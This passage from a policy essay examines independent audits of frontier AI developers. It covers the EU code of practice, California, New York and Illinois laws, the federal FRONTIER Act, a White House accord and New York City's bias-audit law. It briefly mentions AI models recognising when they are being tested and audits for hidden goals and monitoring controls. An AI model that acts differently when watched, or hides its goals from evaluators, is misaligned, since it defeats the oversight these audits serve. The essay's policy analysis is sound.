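The blog puts the odds of such a fall happening by luck at one in 14,000, which makes luck a poor explanation. Better audits, gentler inspectors or an easier selection of audits could each explain it. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, also improved, but gentler inspectors might have helped them too. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

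An inspector for AI would be open to the same pressure, and the White House has already removed one director of CAISI. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding the inspector from several sources, choosing many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. These measures would make the inspector harder for one government to weaken, but also harder to set up. Staffing would be difficult in any case, because the field is so small that many of the staff would have to judge former colleagues.

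### Would standards freeze immature methods?

AI changes in months, too quickly for standards that take years to write. Suppose a committee in 2025 had required evaluators to search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the person testing it. That would have worked fairly well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the latest Claude and GPT models rarely mention the user's identity. An evaluator who followed the rule today would find little and could still claim to have complied. Developers would also learn to satisfy the rule without reducing the risk. Lane observes that AI standards often trail the technology, and the network's guidance already does, since it leaves out agents.

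Brundage and colleagues share this worry, and they propose fixing the goals of an audit while letting the methods change. Carnahan and Phelps describe a similar distinction in engineering, between a standard that requires a water pipe to withstand a certain pressure and one that requires it to be copper of a certain thickness. The pressure standard lets manufacturers use better materials when they appear. An equivalent rule for AI might require evaluators to show that their test would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one, instead of requiring them to run a particular test.

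Anyone can measure the pressure in a pipe, but there is no agreed way to show that a test would have revealed an AI system's ability. A standard made only of goals would leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement, and Brundage and colleagues accept that loose standards encourage developers to seek a lenient opinion. A reasonable compromise would be to make permanent the duties that don't depend on the state of the science, and give every rule about methods an expiry date. Evaluators can already keep their logs, record which evidence they read, hold back some test questions for the final score, and test the public product without warning. TÜV Rheinland could have looked at some invoices, and QinetiQ could have read the reports, without better science.

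## What does the law require, and have audit mandates worked?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outsider to check its claims about catastrophic risk. Illinois has passed such a law, but its audits start in 2028. The European Union comes close to requiring outside checks, with two potentially large exceptions. Most other measures are bills, recommendations or promises.

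| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Yes for companies that signed the code, with two exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but developers must describe any they use |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No; these laws regulate the auditors |
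| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Reportedly one audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, not passed | Yes, if it passes |
| White House accord | Pledge by six companies | Promised, with no penalty |

### Europe's duty and its two exceptions

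The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, not from the EU AI Act itself. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission some other way.

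A signatory to the code must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators early enough but couldn't appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

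The second exception partly depends on the company's own behaviour. Evaluators are scarce, and to count as qualified they have to agree to protect confidential information. A company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, such as a veto over the findings, then advertise for 20 days, find nobody and go ahead without an evaluation. But it would have to justify the missing evaluation in its report to the EU's AI Office, which could then ask questions.

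### California regulates the auditors first

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise. The law also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Developers have to describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any.

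Governor Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September. One of these, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit in California without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. The law defines an audit narrowly, so a test for hidden goals in a model would probably not count unless some state law required one.

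SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anybody to hire one. A developer may pay its IVO "reasonable market rates" but may not make the payment depend on the result. If somebody later sues over harm from the system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

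An earlier version of the law offered developers much stronger legal protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, a court can weigh the audit along with everything else. Mondaq calls the law's wording on this unclear, so developers can't yet know how much an audit would help them in court.

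Newsom then moved the deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register of auditors. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on stricter measures, including whether to require large developers to host IVOs in their offices.

The advice came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations: the state should set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advice also calls for the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers,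 as the Gujarat reform assigned auditors to factories. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will sign or veto them.

Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that California now requires companies offering companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits.

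### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act requires only one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. If that is right, the audit could be several models out of date within a year or two.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which is the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Most of its duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework and pay outsiders to check every year that they follow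 it. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the public will get redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports.

The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak test can pass by running it every time, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a similar problem with an audit that OpenAI has proposed for federal law. That audit would check whether a lab follows its own framework, but not whether the lab's public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

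TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state house, replied that boutique firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both have a point, because very few organisations can judge whether a framework is good enough, but Illinois auditors mostly have to check only whether the developer followed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

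A less noticed part of the law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. It bars developers from materially misrepresenting catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, according to National Law Review. Penalties under the law can reach $3 million per violation. That is small for these companies, but it means a misleading safety claim can have legal consequences even before anyone audits it.

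### The federal draft and the federal bill

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to be audited twice a year by a licensed IVO, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing institute, ten times its current funding.

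The draft's sponsors split it into separate bills and introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In mid-September the Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The Act has not become law.

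The bill has two levels of outside checks. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece that goes through the text, large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development in three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO would assess them continuously, including models used only inside the company.

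This second check comes much closer to validating a safety claim. It is also much harder, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

The bill would also override some state law. Trahan's office said that under the June draft, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Khan warns that under OpenAI's similar plan, there could be years with neither system working if Congress overrides the state laws before anyone has built the methods and licensed the assessors.

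### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

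The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outsider also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

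Desai criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an outside evaluator or what "independent" means. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. A company could hire METR for three months or a consultancy for a week. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers mentions publishing them. As in Illinois, the evaluator checks whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are sufficient.

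Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does state that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. A pledge can still change behaviour, particularly when six rivals make it publicly on the same day, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken any specific sentence of this one.

### How independent verification organisations are meant to work

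California, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act all draw on the same idea. In its usual form it has these steps:

1. The government decides on an outcome, such as a yearly risk of catastrophe below some level, and leaves the method open.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to check whether AI systems meet it, and explain how they would do so.
3. A developer chooses one of the licensed organisations and pays it.
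4. The organisation tests the system or examines the company, and certifies it or refuses.
5. A pass may bring a legal benefit, such as a better position in a lawsuit.
6. The government watches the verifiers and can take away a licence.

The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that governments license. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version he called "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom turned that into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. (Hadfield also sat on the panel that advised Newsom this autumn.)

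Hadfield's proposal required developers to buy oversight, but in Fathom's later *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to earn public trust and "legal clarity". California followed the voluntary approach, while the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

Other states have taken only limited steps. Virginia has ordered a study of, among other things, whether there are measurable ways to determine AI risk and what a system of IVOs would cost. Connecticut has passed a voluntary pilot programme that lasts several years. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

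### Who would the verifiers be competing to please?

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that a test written into a statute could be useless by the time the statute takes effect. Private verifiers, they say, can hire specialists quickly and change their methods every month. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, licensing competing organisations to check compliance, and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unreliable in practice.

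The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished, accepts much of this but objects to step three. If developers choose and pay the verifiers, verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient. The evidence from Gujarat's factories suggests this is a serious problem. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because a verifier can still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report.

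The small number of customers makes the problem worse. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, so a verifier that specialised in them would lose about a fifth of its possible clients by offending one. An auditor with hundreds of factories to choose from would face a much smaller threat.

The threat of losing a licence might deter a verifier from sloppy work that an inspector can see, but it works badly if the government waits for real-world failures, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier certifies five developers whose systems each have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe per year, five times a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.995^50, or about 78%. The verifier would therefore probably have no failures on its record after a decade, and the government would otherwise revoke its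 licence only after a catastrophe had happened.

California's advisers suggest that officials could assign the verifiers, which deals with the objection most directly. The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep choosing, but have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Those studies would document problems well but be a slow way to fix them. Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

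The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This would improve incentives, at least for losses below the policy limit.

Governments could also do the testing themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. Khan argues that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private audit industry.

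But a government tester can be weak in other ways. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal institute would have to evaluate each model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline. Review by an understaffed institute would then be a formality. Anthropic has proposed a stronger version, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. That would need an institute with far more people and money than the present one, whose reports the White House stopped in June. The amuse on X essay warns of delay under either system. It argues that if only a few bodies may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban on new companies.

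Assigning private verifiers and having a government team repeat a sample of their work seems the best of these options for now. Once there are enough competent verifiers to assign, this would keep most of the speed and expertise that supporters want.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify job candidates before using it on them.

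The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects, then divides that share by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 meets the audit requirement by publishing the number.

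For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices that a job applicant should be able to find. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers that published no audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it made this decision, or why.

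An outsider couldn't tell which of the 373 employers that had posted no audit were violating the law. About 93 would be in violation if a quarter of them used a covered tool, and none would be if no employer used one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that its recruiters didn't rely on the tool very heavily. Employers had good reason to do this, since a published ratio of 0.5 would help anyone suing them for discrimination. As with private versions on Chatbot Arena, the public sees only the scores that companies chose to publish.

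In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because most applicants learn about a tool only from the notice, and an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply won't post one. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

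The gap between one and 17 shows that some of the problem was weak enforcement, which a city can fix with better-trained staff. But better training can't fully solve the problem of scope, because to prove a violation, an inspector would have to find out how much weight recruiters gave a score. That weight may vary between recruiters and leave no record.

The frontier AI laws do better here, because revenue is fairly easy to check and there are only a handful of companies to watch. Computing power is harder to check, since developers often don't publish how much they used. The exceptions also still depend on the developer's judgement. A developer in Europe initially decides whether its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an old one, and a developer in Illinois has to decide whether it has modified a model substantially enough to need a new report.

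The EU's requirement to justify a missing evaluation is a simple remedy that New York City could have used. If every large employer had to file a signed statement saying whether it used a covered tool and, if not, why not, inspectors would have had 373 statements to check.
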